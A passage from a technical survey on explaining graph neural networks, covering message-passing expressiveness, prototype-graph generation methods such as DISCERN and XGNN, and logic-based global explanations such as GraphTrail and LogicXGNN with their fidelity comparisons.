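| Next to the H₂N group | 3 | $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 4} \approx 0.29$ |
| Next to the other nitrogen | 1 | $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 2} \approx 0.41$ |

A component with weight 1 on nitrogen and a constant of −0.35 is inactive at the first carbon and active at the second. No pattern of radius 1 can describe this component.

Geerts and colleagues prove that graph convolutional networks (GCNs) are at most one round ahead of colour refinement, so a GCN with three layers can't distinguish nodes that have the same colour after four rounds. A sum-aggregation network with an extra layer can use the same information, so the negative half of Barceló and colleagues' theorem also applies to GCNs, and they still can't detect triangles.

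The positive half doesn't carry over to GCNs. Consider a carbon and a nitrogen bonded to each other and to nothing else. Both have $d = 2$, so each gets half its own vector plus half its neighbour's:

$$\text{C: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0,1) = (0.5,\,0.5), \qquad \text{N: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0,1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1,0) = (0.5,\,0.5)$$

After one layer the two atoms have the same vector, and no later layer can separate them. The network can no longer distinguish a carbon next to a nitrogen from a nitrogen next to a carbon, even though the two atoms have different labels and different unfolding trees. Adding a learned constant doesn't separate them either, because both atoms get the same one.

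This happens because a plain GCN multiplies a node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors by the same matrix, and here also by the same factor. Geerts and colleagues show that plain GCNs can't simulate colour refinement, but can if they learn how much weight to give the node itself. Kipf and Welling had already suggested such a parameter. With a weight of 0.5 on the atom itself and 1 on its neighbour, the carbon gets (0.5, 1) and the nitrogen gets (1, 0.5).

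One of Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' explanations for repeated subgraphs is that one rule holds at the carbon of a C–N bond and another at the nitrogen. The example shows that this is impossible in an isolated C–N pair, where both atoms have the same vector. In most molecules the two atoms have other neighbours, and their vectors differ. In methylamine with its hydrogens, for example, the first layer's sum for hydrogen is 0.95 at the carbon and 0.71 at the nitrogen.

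### Other ways of combining messages

A network can take the maximum or the mean of the vectors of a node's neighbours instead of the sum. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) covers networks that use one of these three in every layer. The choice changes which patterns a network can detect.

A network that takes the maximum over neighbours can detect whether at least one neighbour has a property, but can't count how many do. According to Soeteman and colleagues, such networks can express exactly the formulas of modal logic, which is graded modal logic restricted to "at least one neighbour". For example, they can't distinguish a nitrogen bonded to one oxygen from a nitrogen bonded to two, if nothing else is attached.

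Taking the mean also loses the number of neighbours, but it keeps the proportion of each kind. If hydrogens are left out, formaldehyde is C–O and carbon dioxide is O–C–O. In both, all the carbon's neighbours are oxygens and all the oxygens' neighbours are carbons, so every layer gives the two carbons the same vector.

Unique node identifiers solve much of the problem. Soeteman and colleagues give every node a different number, called a key, and study networks whose answer doesn't depend on which numbers the nodes got. In one example, the network detects a triangle in which one node has the label $p$, seen from one of the other two nodes. The network first uses a graded modal formula to check the degrees and labels. It then adds up the keys of all $p$-nodes one step away, and separately the keys of all $p$-nodes at the end of a two-step walk. In the triangle, both sums equal the key of the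 same node, so their difference is zero. In a hexagon with the same unfolding trees, the sums are the keys of two different nodes, so their difference isn't zero.

The table shows which networks can express each of two properties on all graphs, if they can use any function to combine a node's vector with its messages.

| Aggregation | Keys | "At least two neighbours are oxygens" | "The graph is a single triangle" |
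|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | No | No | No |
| Mean | No | No | No |
| Sum | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With sum aggregation, keys and arbitrary combination functions, a network can express every property that depends only on the ego-graph of some fixed radius, including all ego-graph patterns. But this requires discontinuous combination functions. If the functions are continuous and the output must be clearly positive or clearly negative, keys do not increase what the network can express.

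Some graphs already have keys, such as the coordinates of atoms in space, which identify each atom uniquely. Random numbers usually work as keys too, but the output may then change from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues propose another solution, which is to run a more powerful model on every ego-graph separately and then combine the outputs. The networks in the INSIDE-GNN experiments have none of these additions.

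### The triangles and betweenness values on BA2

BA2 nodes have no labels, so a GCN can only use the pattern of degrees around a node. But several descriptions by Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues mention triangles, clustering coefficients or betweenness.

A BA2 graph is essentially a tree of 20 nodes with a motif attached. If the motif is a house, the graph's double cover has 50 nodes and consists of two copies of the tree joined by the ten-node graph without triangles. Each copy of a node gets the same vector as the original in all three layers. The house rule therefore holds at both copies of every node where it held before. But the rule's best description requires a triangle nearby, so that description is false at every node of the double cover. A readout that averages the node vectors would also assign the double cover to the house class.

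The network could instead be using a simple difference in node degrees. Suppose the house joins the tree at its tip. A floor node then has one neighbour of degree 2 and one of degree 3, and so does a ring node next to the point where the ring joins the tree. But the floor node's neighbour of degree 2 leads on to another node of degree 3, whereas the ring node's leads on to another node of degree 2. A GCN has this information by its second layer and can use it without detecting the triangle. This would fit the mask experiments, in which removing edges from ring graphs made the network predict "house" although no triangle had appeared.

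The betweenness values allow an even more direct check. One description of a third-layer rule for the ring class requires a betweenness of exactly 0.0761, which is the value for a ring node next to the attachment point. Such a node lies on the shortest paths from its other ring neighbour to the attachment point and to the 20 tree nodes. This accounts for 21 of the 276 pairs of other nodes in a 25-node graph, and 21/276 is 0.0761.

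If we attach ten more nodes to a tree node at least four edges away, the ring node's betweenness becomes 31/561, or about 0.055, and the description is no longer true. But the change is too far away to affect a three-layer GCN, so the rule still holds. The description identifies the right node by a property that depends on the size of the dataset's graphs. The only properties in the BA2 descriptions that message passing can compute on all graphs are the degree and its sum and mean over the neighbourhood.

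### True on this dataset or true on all graphs

The descriptions are still accurate. On BA2, practically all triangles belong to houses, so "near a triangle" and "near a house-like arrangement of degrees" pick out almost the same nodes. The network computes the arrangement of degrees, but "near a triangle" is a shorter way to tell a reader where it responds.

Such coincidences are common. Chen and colleagues note that colour refinement distinguishes almost all pairs of different graphs. They also show that on a *finite* set of graphs, if message passing separates all graphs with different counts of a pattern, some network can approximate the count as closely as desired. Theorems about hexagons and double covers don't rule this out for a dataset that contains neither.

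Node labels make coincidences more likely, because fewer nodes have the same tree. In a dataset without the six-membered ring C–N–O–C–N–O or anything similar, a network could detect oxaziridine by its labels alone. Two of the Mutagen patterns, a nitrogen with two oxygens and a nitrogen with two hydrogens, are stars, which a network with sum aggregation can detect around their centres on any graph. It can't always detect a connected group of six carbons, because cyclohexane has one and cyclopropane doesn't, yet their carbons have the same trees. If the dataset has few small carbon rings, this will hardly affect the score.

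However, labels that identify individual nodes can make learned rules less general. *Enhancing Logical Expressiveness in Graph Neural Networks via Path-Neighbor Aggregation* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs. These networks can't learn a rule in which two paths must pass through the *same* intermediate entity before they separate, because they can't distinguish it from a rule that allows two different entities. Giving the shared entity its own label solves this, but the learned rule then applies only to that entity.

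Whether a pattern matches the nodes where the rule holds and whether the network computes that pattern are therefore separate questions that need separate tests. WRAcc measures only how well the pattern matches those nodes in the data. Colour refinement can test whether the network could be computing the pattern, without running the network. For a rule from layer $\ell$ of a GCN, the test runs $\ell+1$ rounds of refinement on the whole dataset and groups the nodes by colour. If the pattern is true of some nodes in a group and false of others, the GCN can't be computing it, even on this dataset. If no group is mixed, the GCN might be computing it there.

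The claim can be tested for all graphs by adding the double covers and repeating the comparison. A pattern that differs between a node and its copies fails the test. Passing is weaker evidence, because double covers break up only cycles of odd length. The double cover of a square is two squares, so testing a pattern that contains a square requires a different comparison graph, such as a ring of eight nodes.

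## Can a graph generated from the network describe a feature better?

INSIDE-GNN describes each activation rule from the data alone. It never runs the network on a mined subgraph to check whether the rule's components become active, a weakness that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues mention at the end of the INSIDE-GNN paper. Their follow-up method, DISCERN, builds a small graph edge by edge and runs the network on it, searching for the graph whose central node comes closest to the rule. The result is a prototype graph, a single example that represents the whole feature.

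### How close is a graph to a rule?

DISCERN takes the central node's vector in the rule's layer and reduces every value above 1 to 1. Call the result $\epsilon$, and let $a_k$ be 1 if component $k$ belongs to the rule $A$ and 0 otherwise. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues try three measures of proximity:

$$\mathrm{Cos}(A) = \frac{\sum_k a_k \epsilon_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{CE}(A) = \sum_k a_k \log \epsilon_k, \qquad \mathrm{Rel}(A) = \mathrm{CE}(A) - \max_{r}\,\mathrm{CE}(r)$$

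The cosine is highest when the rule's components are equally active and all others are inactive. Cross-entropy (CE) ignores components outside the rule, but is minus infinity if any component inside it is inactive. The relative measure subtracts the best cross-entropy of any other rule, to favour graphs that activate only this rule. It works badly when another rule is a subset of this one, because the logarithms are never positive and so the smaller rule always scores at least as well.

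Suppose a layer has three components and the rule consists of the first two, so the target is (1, 1, 0). The last column gives the ordinary distance to this target, the measure the paper uses to compare methods.

| Vector | Activates the rule? | Cosine | Cross-entropy | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Yes | 1 | −1.39 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Yes | 0.82 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0.1, 1) | Yes | 0.55 | −2.30 | 1.35 |
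| (1, 0, 0) | No | 0.71 | −∞ | 1 |
| (3, 3, 0) | Yes | 1 | 0 | 2.83 |

The cosine ranks (1, 0, 0), which doesn't activate the rule, above (1, 0.1, 1), which does. Cross-entropy fits the definition of a rule better because a rule allows any activity outside it.

### Growing a realistic graph

A graph can come close to a rule without resembling anything in the data, so DISCERN adds a realism score. One part averages, over all edges, the log-probability of an edge between those two labels. The other averages, over all nodes, the log-probability that a node with that label has that many neighbours. This second part gives some credit for higher numbers, because the graph may be a fragment whose atoms lack some of their bonds. The total score is

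$$\beta \cdot \text{proximity} + (1-\beta) \cdot \text{realism}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

The experiments can't have used exactly this formula. With the cosine, its score can be at most 0.5, but the paper shows a graph with a score of 1.6. The paper also reports that graphs become more realistic as $\beta$ increases, although a larger $\beta$ gives realism less weight in the formula.

The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, as in one of the faster rule searches, but over graphs. Each child in the search tree has one more edge than its parent. To evaluate a graph, the method adds random edges until the graph is too wide for the layer or has more than ten edges or six nodes. The next branch to explore is the one with the highest value of

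$$\frac{M}{n} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

where $M$ is the total score of the finished graphs below that branch, $n$ is their number, and $N$ counts the visits to the parent. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried. A search of 5,000 rounds takes 20 to 50 seconds per rule.

DISCERN also restricts which edges it may add. Let $r$ be the distance from the centre to the farthest node so far.

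- No edge may bring an existing node closer to the centre.
- A new node may attach only to a node at distance $r-1$ or $r$.
- An edge between two existing nodes must have at least one end at distance $r$.

The graph therefore grows in shells. Once it contains an atom two bonds from the centre, the centre can't get another neighbour. We can still build any connected graph this way, but the search can't build the same graph in many different orders.

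Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues justify the restriction by saying that a valid edge leaves the centre's vector in layer $r-1$ unchanged. Degree normalisation makes this false for a GCN. If the hydrogen of H–C–N is the centre, then $r=2$ and attaching a second nitrogen to the carbon is valid. But the new edge lowers the factor on the carbon's vector in layer 1 from $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 3} \approx 0.41$ to $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 4} \approx 0.35$. The error doesn't harm the search, because the search runs the network on the finished graph.

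### Generated graphs against mined subgraphs

The table gives the mean distance to the target over all rules of each network. Lower is better.

| Dataset | Random graphs | Mined subgraphs | DISCERN, cosine | DISCERN, cross-entropy | DISCERN, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.34 |
| Aids | 4.12 | 3.62 | 3.18 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Mutagen | 4.63 | 3.90 | 3.47 | 3.76 | 3.75 |
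| BBBP | 4.34 | 3.47 | 3.15 | 3.45 | 3.48 |
| Proteins | 5.32 | Failed | 4.42 | 4.54 | 4.55 |
| BA2 | 6.59 | Failed | 4.61 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

Measured by cosine, DISCERN's graphs are 9 to 12 per cent closer than mined subgraphs on the four datasets where mining worked. The advantage is smaller with the other two measures, and on BBBP it almost disappears. DISCERN also produced graphs for BA2 and Proteins, where mining fails because there are few or no labels.

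The distance is a poor test of whether a graph activates its rule. In the earlier example, (3, 3, 0) activates the rule but is twice as far from the target as a vector of zeros, which is at distance 1.41. With 20 components, a vector of zeros is at most $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$ from the target. On BA2, DISCERN's graphs are farther away than that on average, but they may still activate their rules, since strong activation also increases the distance. Counting how many of the generated graphs activate their rule would be more informative.

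The comparison also favours DISCERN with the cosine, because the cosine and the distance both penalise activity outside the rule and WRAcc does not. The baseline results also differ between the two versions of the paper. In the shorter first version, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report distances on Mutagen of 4.17 for mined subgraphs, 4.13 for random graphs and 3.39 for DISCERN. Mined subgraphs were thus slightly worse than random graphs in that version, but clearly better in the later one.

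The three measures also lead to very different graphs for the same rule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compare graphs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the size of the first graph. On Mutagen, the graphs found with the cosine are closer to ego-graphs picked at random from the dataset (0.66) than to the graphs found with cross-entropy (0.76). The same is true on Aids and BBBP.

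### What the generated graphs look like

For one Mutagen rule, DISCERN's result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Mining describes the rule by part of an amine group, a nitrogen with two hydrogens. DISCERN finds the same fragment with cross-entropy, ammonia with the relative measure, and vinylidene with the cosine. Vinylidene is a CH₂ group attached to another carbon and contains no nitrogen. All three graphs have an atom with at least two hydrogens. The rule may respond to that, but no single prototype can express it, because the atom in a prototype must be a specific element.

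Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs they generate can be too specific. If a feature depends only on which labels are nearby, the graph will still show particular bonds. They suggest fixing this with further checks or a "wild-card label".

For another rule, two of the three measures led to a graph containing a hydrogen with two bonds, which is chemically impossible. The realism score should have prevented this, but it averages over the whole graph, so ordinary atoms can offset an impossible one. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that replacing this hydrogen with two separate ones, one on each carbon, gives a realistic graph with a similar vector. We would expect the vectors to be similar because each carbon receives a message from a hydrogen either way.

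### Graphs for a whole class

*XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) had already generated graphs to explain a network, but for an output class instead of a hidden feature. It trains a second network, the generator, to add one edge at a time. The generator's reward is higher when the explained network gives the class a high probability, both for the current graph and for ten random completions of it, and lower when the graph breaks rules, such as when an atom has more bonds than its valency allows.

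In one experiment, the network classified graphs by whether they had a cycle. All the graphs XGNN generated for the class with cycles had one, and none of those for the other class did. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the network very likely detects cycles. But it could instead be using the average number of neighbours per node. A connected graph has a cycle exactly when that average is at least two, and this network receives every node's degree as input and averages over the nodes. A graph made of a triangle and five separate edges would distinguish the two explanations, since it has a cycle but an average of only 1.2 neighbours. XGNN's examples can't distinguish them because it generates only connected graphs.

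Generated examples can also contradict each other. On MUTAG, many graphs generated for the non-mutagenic class contained chlorine, which suggested that the network treats chlorine as a sign that a molecule is harmless. The generator then produced graphs with chlorine that the network classed as mutagenic. Yuan and colleagues see this as a possible flaw in the network, but the network may never have followed the rule that the first examples suggested.

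Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compared XGNN with INSIDE-GNN on Mutagen, using 20 generated graphs per class with at most six nodes each. Only one of the 40 graphs, a carbon bonded to two other carbons and a hydrogen, occurred in the dataset. It appears in 21,100 ego-graphs, so we learn little about mutagenicity from it. For the other 39, the largest part shared with any molecule covered 60 per cent of the graph on average. This is a fair criticism of XGNN's realism, and Yuan and colleagues also warn that their graphs may not be real compounds. But the comparison is one-sided, because INSIDE-GNN takes its subgraphs from the dataset, so they always occur there.

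XGNN does no better when given the same task as DISCERN. With DISCERN's measures as the reward and the same 5,000 runs of the network per rule, its mean distance on Mutagen was 4.46 to 4.61, compared with 4.63 for random graphs.

Another difficulty is that the graph with the highest score may not show what the network relies on. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) studied a network that recognises four motifs attached to larger random graphs. Its accuracy was above 99 per cent for every class with the motifs present and close to zero without them. Yet the motifs alone did not have the highest class probability, and their vectors were far from those of the original graphs. On MUTAG, two meaningless graphs, one with nearly all possible edges and the other almost a simple path, reached a class probability of nearly 100 per cent.

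Yue and colleagues respond by training the generator to imitate the dataset and by discarding graphs with an unusual ratio of edges to nodes. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) samples plausible graphs, then picks the one with the highest class probability. *DGPExplainer* (2026), which deals with graphs that change over time, takes its prototypes from explanations of real examples. In its experiments, XGNN produced an empty graph for one class because the network gave that class its highest probability for a graph with nothing in it. This result accurately reflects the network's behavior but doesn't show a reader what the class looks like.

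### A typical case from the data

Kamal and colleagues also start from real examples. They take the ego-graphs that activate a rule and choose the median, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. The median is certain to be realistic and to activate the rule.

This requires a distance between graphs of different sizes whose nodes have no fixed order. Vayer, Chapel and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs*, introduced the one that Kamal and colleagues use, the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Give each graph a total weight of 1, spread evenly over its nodes. A matching $\pi$ states how much of node $i$'s weight in the first graph goes to node $j$ in the second. The distance is the cost of the cheapest matching:

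$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Bigl[(1-\alpha)\, d(a_i, b_j) + \alpha\, \bigl|C_1(i,k) - C_2(j,l)\bigr|\Bigr]\, \pi_{ij}\, \pi_{kl}$$

The first term penalizes matching nodes whose labels $a_i$ and $b_j$ differ. The second compares pairs of nodes, so if $i$ and $k$ are two steps apart, the nodes matched to them, $j$ and $l$, should be too. When $C_1$ and $C_2$ contain shortest-path lengths, the distance between the graphs is zero only if they are identical up to the numbering of their nodes.

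Kamal and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9, which gives structure much more weight than labels. Without hydrogens, propane is the chain C–C–C. Cyclopropane has the same labels, but its first and third carbons are one step apart instead of two. This changes two of the nine ordered pairs of atoms, so its distance from propane is 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.20. The chain C–C–O has the same structure as propane but one different label. With one-hot labels and squared Euclidean cost, a mismatch costs 2, so its distance from propane is 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.07. Closing the ring therefore counts three times as much as replacing a carbon with an oxygen. This seems backwards for toxic groups, where an atom's identity can be decisive.

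Computing all pairwise distances is slow, so Kamal and colleagues approximate the median. They pick ego-graphs at random, favouring those far from the ones already picked, and stop when a new pick is practically a duplicate. For one Mutagen rule with 3,490 ego-graphs, this used 35 per cent of them and saved almost 60 per cent of the time, but the approximate median lacked a nitrogen that the true median contained. Kamal and colleagues suggest that leaving out duplicates may make the result more representative. But a typical case should reflect how often each surrounding occurs, and without duplicates, one found at 900 of 1,000 activating atoms may count no more than one found once.

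The median usually contains atoms that are irrelevant to the rule. Kamal and colleagues repeatedly remove the atom whose removal raises the cosine most, until no removal raises it further. For one Aids rule, this raised the cosine from 0.48 to 0.65 and left a ring of five atoms. The pruned graph is still part of a real molecule, but it may no longer activate the rule, because the cosine can rise while one of the rule's components drops to zero.

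### An example is not a description

A description is true or false of any node, including nodes in molecules that were not in the method's data. A prototype graph shows one node that activates the rule (if the search succeeded), but doesn't determine which other nodes should count as similar. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026) describes a related difficulty in drawing prototypes. Colouring each node by the most common label among the matching subgraphs gives only a rough picture. For example, a position with oxygen in 60 per cent of the matches and nitrogen in the rest would appear as oxygen.

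We could give a prototype a truth condition by counting it as true of every node whose ego-graph contains it. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues rely on containment when they use DISCERN's graphs as masks. On Mutagen, removing the matching part of a molecule lowered the predicted probability by 0.32 to 0.37 on average, compared with 0.18 for GNNExplainer's masks and 0.58 for the nodes that activate a rule. But a prototype defined by containment is an ordinary ego-graph pattern, so DISCERN would be a different way to search the same pattern language, which can't express absence, upper limits or alternatives.

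Another option is to treat every graph within a certain distance of the prototype as a match. With the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance and a limit of 0.1, the prototype C–C–C would match C–C–O but not cyclopropane. A feature that ignores rings but requires carbon would do the opposite, and no limit can reproduce that because cyclopropane is farther from the prototype than C–C–O.

We still don't know which changes leave the feature intact. Some recent methods address this for predictions rather than hidden features. *MPGE* (2026) searches for an altered version of a molecule that keeps the same predicted class, and requires at least one change so that it can't return the original. *GCFX* (2026) explains a model as a whole by generating counterfactuals, which are slightly altered graphs that show what would change the prediction.

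The same could work for an activation rule. A Mutagen prototype with six atoms, each with ten possible labels, allows 54 single replacements, which is few compared with the 5,000 rounds DISCERN needs to find the prototype. If the rule stays active whatever atom is in a position, that position gets the wildcard. Adding atoms would reveal upper limits, for example when a component is active at the nitrogen of methylamine but not at that of dimethylamine.

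Single changes are not enough if the feature allows alternatives. Suppose a rule requires a fluorine or a chlorine nearby and the prototype contains both. Removing either one leaves the rule active, so both look irrelevant, but removing both switches it off. The description needs an OR to record that result, and a single graph can't express one.

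## What do logical combinations of subgraphs add?

A feature such as "a fluorine or a chlorine nearby" needs an OR, and "no fluorine nearby" needs a NOT. Several methods add both. They treat subgraphs as yes-or-no statements about a graph, called concepts, and join these concepts into a formula. Most of these methods explain the network's output, so a typical formula is "the network predicts class 1 if the graph contains concept A and not concept B".

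Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, created a dataset that requires such formulas. BAMultiShapes has 1,000 random graphs, to which they attached houses, wheels and grids. Graphs with exactly two of the three motifs are in class 1, and graphs with none, one or all three are in class 0. If H, W and G stand for the motifs, class 1 is

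$$(H \wedge W \wedge \neg G) \vee (H \wedge G \wedge \neg W) \vee (W \wedge G \wedge \neg H)$$

Subgraphs joined only with AND and OR can't express this, because adding the third motif to a graph of class 1 moves it to class 0.

### Clusters of local explanations

GLGExplainer, which Azzolin and colleagues tested on this dataset, starts from explanations of single predictions. It uses an earlier method, PGExplainer, to give every edge of a graph a weight, then drops the low-weight edges. Each connected piece that remains is a local explanation. A second GNN turns each piece into a vector of ten numbers, and GLGExplainer assigns the piece to the nearest of a few learned points. The pieces assigned to the same point form one concept. Azzolin and colleagues used six concepts for BAMultiShapes and two for Mutagenicity.

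A small neural network designed to produce logical formulas then learns to predict the explained network's answer from the concepts present in a graph. The reader sees the formulas and one representative piece for each concept. For Mutagenicity, the formulas are

$$\text{class 0: } P_1 \vee (P_0 \wedge P_1), \qquad \text{class 1: } P_0$$

Azzolin and colleagues omit negations from their printed formulas, so any concept missing from a clause must be absent from the molecule. The second formula therefore means "$P_0$ and not $P_1$", and the first reduces to $P_1$. Read literally, the two formulas would put a molecule with both concepts in both classes.

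### Unfolding trees as concepts

GLGExplainer can only be as good as its local explanations. *GRAPHTRAIL* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) avoids them by using unfolding trees as concepts. A graph with $n$ nodes has only $n$ unfolding trees of a given depth, far fewer than it has subgraphs. In most networks, nodes with the same tree have the same vector, so the method can compute each tree's vector once and reuse it.

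GraphTrail ranks the trees by their Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a team's result. Here the players are the trees in a set $C$, and $V(S)$ measures how well the network predicts the true classes when its readout includes only nodes whose trees are in $S$:

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|C|-|S|-1)!}{|C|!}\,\bigl(V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr)$$

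Suppose there are two trees, and $V$ is 0 with neither, 4 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 10 with both. The first tree adds 4 on its own and 8 when the second is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. The second adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4. With many trees there are too many subsets to try them all, so GraphTrail uses a sample.

GraphTrail passes the trees with the highest values to symbolic regression, an evolutionary search over formulas. The search combines the trees with AND, OR, NOT and XOR, and looks for a short formula that agrees with the network's predictions. Because GraphTrail uses the true classes to rank the trees but the predictions to search for a formula, it may discard a tree that mainly leads the network to wrong answers, even though that tree would help explain them.

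The reader doesn't see the trees. GraphTrail replaces each one with the ego-graph that most often produces it in the data.

Armgaan and colleagues define fidelity as the share of test graphs for which the formula predicts the same class as the network. GraphTrail reached 0.87 on BAMultiShapes and 0.72 on Mutagenicity, compared with 0.48 and 0.62 for GLGExplainer. Choosing trees at random instead of by Shapley value lowered GraphTrail's fidelity to 0.54 and 0.55.

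GLGExplainer's results were much lower than Azzolin and colleagues had reported. Armgaan and colleagues suspect that the original Mutagenicity results were inflated, because the code for the local explanations used only training molecules with an NO₂ or NH₂ group. They also found that GLGExplainer put dissimilar pieces in the same cluster. In one run on MUTAG, five pieces drawn at random from a cluster were of four different kinds, so no single piece could represent the cluster.

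### Receptive fields with activations

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, a paper they revised in 2026, build concepts from both a node's surroundings and its hidden vector. They call these concepts predicates. The method has four steps:

1. Train a decision tree to predict the network's answer from the average of the last layer's node vectors. The tree selects a few informative components and a threshold for each.
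2. Give each node a predicate with two parts. One is a Weisfeiler-Leman hash, a code that colour refinement produces for the node's ego-graph without its labels. The other is a list of which selected components reach their thresholds at the node.
3. Record which predicates occur in each graph, and train a second decision tree to predict the network's answer from this table. Its branches are the rules.
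4. Describe each predicate in terms of the input, using common subgraphs and a further decision tree on the node labels.

Geng and colleagues illustrate this with five small graphs. The nodes have type A or B, and the network has one layer with two components. The first decision tree selects component 1 with a threshold of 0.18, and the nodes of the five graphs give six predicates. Three of them are enough to follow the example:

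| Predicate | Hash | Component 1 at least 0.18? | Description in terms of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | cde85e | No | One neighbour, type A |
| $p_2$ | cde85e | Yes | One neighbour, type B |
| $p_3$ | d255lh | Yes | Two neighbours |

The first graph contains $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_4$ but not the other three, and its full description would join all six facts with AND. The second decision tree uses only $p_3$. Graphs with $p_3$ are in class 1, and the rest are in class 0.

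To describe $p_1$ and $p_2$, which have the same hash, the last decision tree looks for a difference in the labels and finds the type of the central node. No other predicate has the hash of $p_3$, so the hash alone identifies it. The final rule is

$$\exists v:\ \deg(v) = 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class 1}, \qquad \forall v:\ \deg(v) \neq 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class 0}$$

Because the rule requires an exact number of neighbours, ego-graph patterns joined with AND and OR can't express it.

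The last step makes the rule broader than $p_3$. A new graph might have a node of degree 2 where component 1 is below 0.18, and the rule would apply but $p_3$ would not. The hash of a degree-2 node also depends on whether its neighbours are linked to each other. The rule is therefore correct for the five graphs but may fail on others.

This second difference also means that the hash can separate nodes that the network can't. In an unlabeled triangle and an unlabeled hexagon, the network gives every node the same vector. But each node's radius-1 ego-graph is a triangle in the first graph and a chain of three nodes in the second, and these have different hashes. Geng and colleagues write that their structural patterns are exactly as expressive as a standard GNN, which would be true if they hashed the unfolding tree instead of the ego-graph.

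### The dispute over grounding

Geng and colleagues criticise GLGExplainer and GraphTrail for measuring fidelity on abstract concepts even though the reader sees subgraphs. A formula can match the network almost perfectly while the subgraphs shown for its concepts are wrong. The missing step is grounding, which turns a concept into a graph or condition that a reader can check in the data.

Their main example is GraphTrail on Mutagenicity. They report that it had 66 per cent fidelity, measured over concepts, and that none of the subgraphs it showed was chemically valid or occurred in the dataset. The tables in the same paper contradict this. They list fidelity as 74 per cent over concepts and 66 per cent over subgraphs, and 62 per cent of the subgraphs as valid. No subgraph was valid on a different dataset, BBBP.

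Geng and colleagues traced the invalid subgraphs to a bug in GraphTrail's code. When the code turns a tree back into a subgraph, it copies the atom labels by list position, which assumes that the two lists are in the same order. The orders can differ, so a hydrogen can end up in a ring. A comment in the code marks this assumption as incorrect.

According to Geng and colleagues, the GraphTrail team acknowledged the problem but replied that it doesn't affect fidelity, which GraphTrail defines on the trees. The team also said they had redrawn the published subgraphs by hand. Their answer is correct for the formula, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the subgraphs.

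Fixing the bug would not be enough, because having a tree and containing an ego-graph that produces it are different conditions. With hydrogens omitted, the oxygens of methanol and dimethyl ether have different trees of depth 1. But a reader who is shown the subgraph C–O for methanol's tree will find it in dimethyl ether too. Armgaan and colleagues also point out that replacing a subgraph with another that has the same trees leaves the fidelity unchanged. A formula about cyclopropane rings could equally well show cyclohexane rings.

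However, colour refinement can check whether a molecule contains a given tree without running the network, so the trees themselves are not abstract. Showing them would solve GraphTrail's grounding problem, but Armgaan and colleagues consider them too hard for people to read. GLGExplainer's clusters are harder to ground, because deciding whether a molecule contains one requires both PGExplainer and the second GNN.

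### Measuring fidelity on what the reader sees

Data-grounded fidelity, the measure that Geng and colleagues propose, applies the formulas using the subgraphs or conditions shown to the reader. A prediction counts as correct only if exactly one class's formula is true and the network chose that class:

$$Fid_D = \frac{\sum_G w_{y(G)}\,\mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(G) = y(G)\bigr]}{\sum_G w_{y(G)}}$$

Here $y(G)$ is the network's class for a test graph $G$, $\hat{y}(G)$ is the class from the formulas, and the weights $w$ are meant to keep a large class from dominating the score. The prediction counts as wrong if both formulas are true of a molecule or if neither is.

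The table compares fidelity over concepts with data-grounded fidelity, in per cent. The networks are GCNs.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, grounded | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, grounded | LogicXGNN, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 58 | 31 | 85 | 80 | 83 |
| BBBP | 53 | No rules | 97 | 50 | 85 |
| Mutagenicity | 62 | 39 | 74 | 66 | 81 |
| NCI1 | 58 | 10 | 69 | 60 | 74 |
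| IMDB-Binary | 54 | 0 | 67 | 35 | 74 |

Every score falls when the test uses the subgraphs. Armgaan and colleagues had already run a similar test on GLGExplainer, whose fidelity on BAMultiShapes fell from 0.48 to zero, but they didn't run it on GraphTrail.

Geng and colleagues also report two measures of the subgraphs' quality. Validity is the share of subgraphs that occur in the dataset's molecules. Coverage is the share of a class that the formulas still classify correctly after the invalid subgraphs are removed.

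| Measure (per cent) | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, Mutagenicity | 100 | 62 | 100 |
| Validity, BBBP | No rules | 0 | 100 |
| Coverage, Mutagenicity class 0 | 6 | 0 | 80 |
| Coverage, Mutagenicity class 1 | 75 | 78 | 83 |
| Coverage, BBBP class 0 | No rules | 0 | 48 |
| Coverage, BBBP class 1 | No rules | 0 | 98 |

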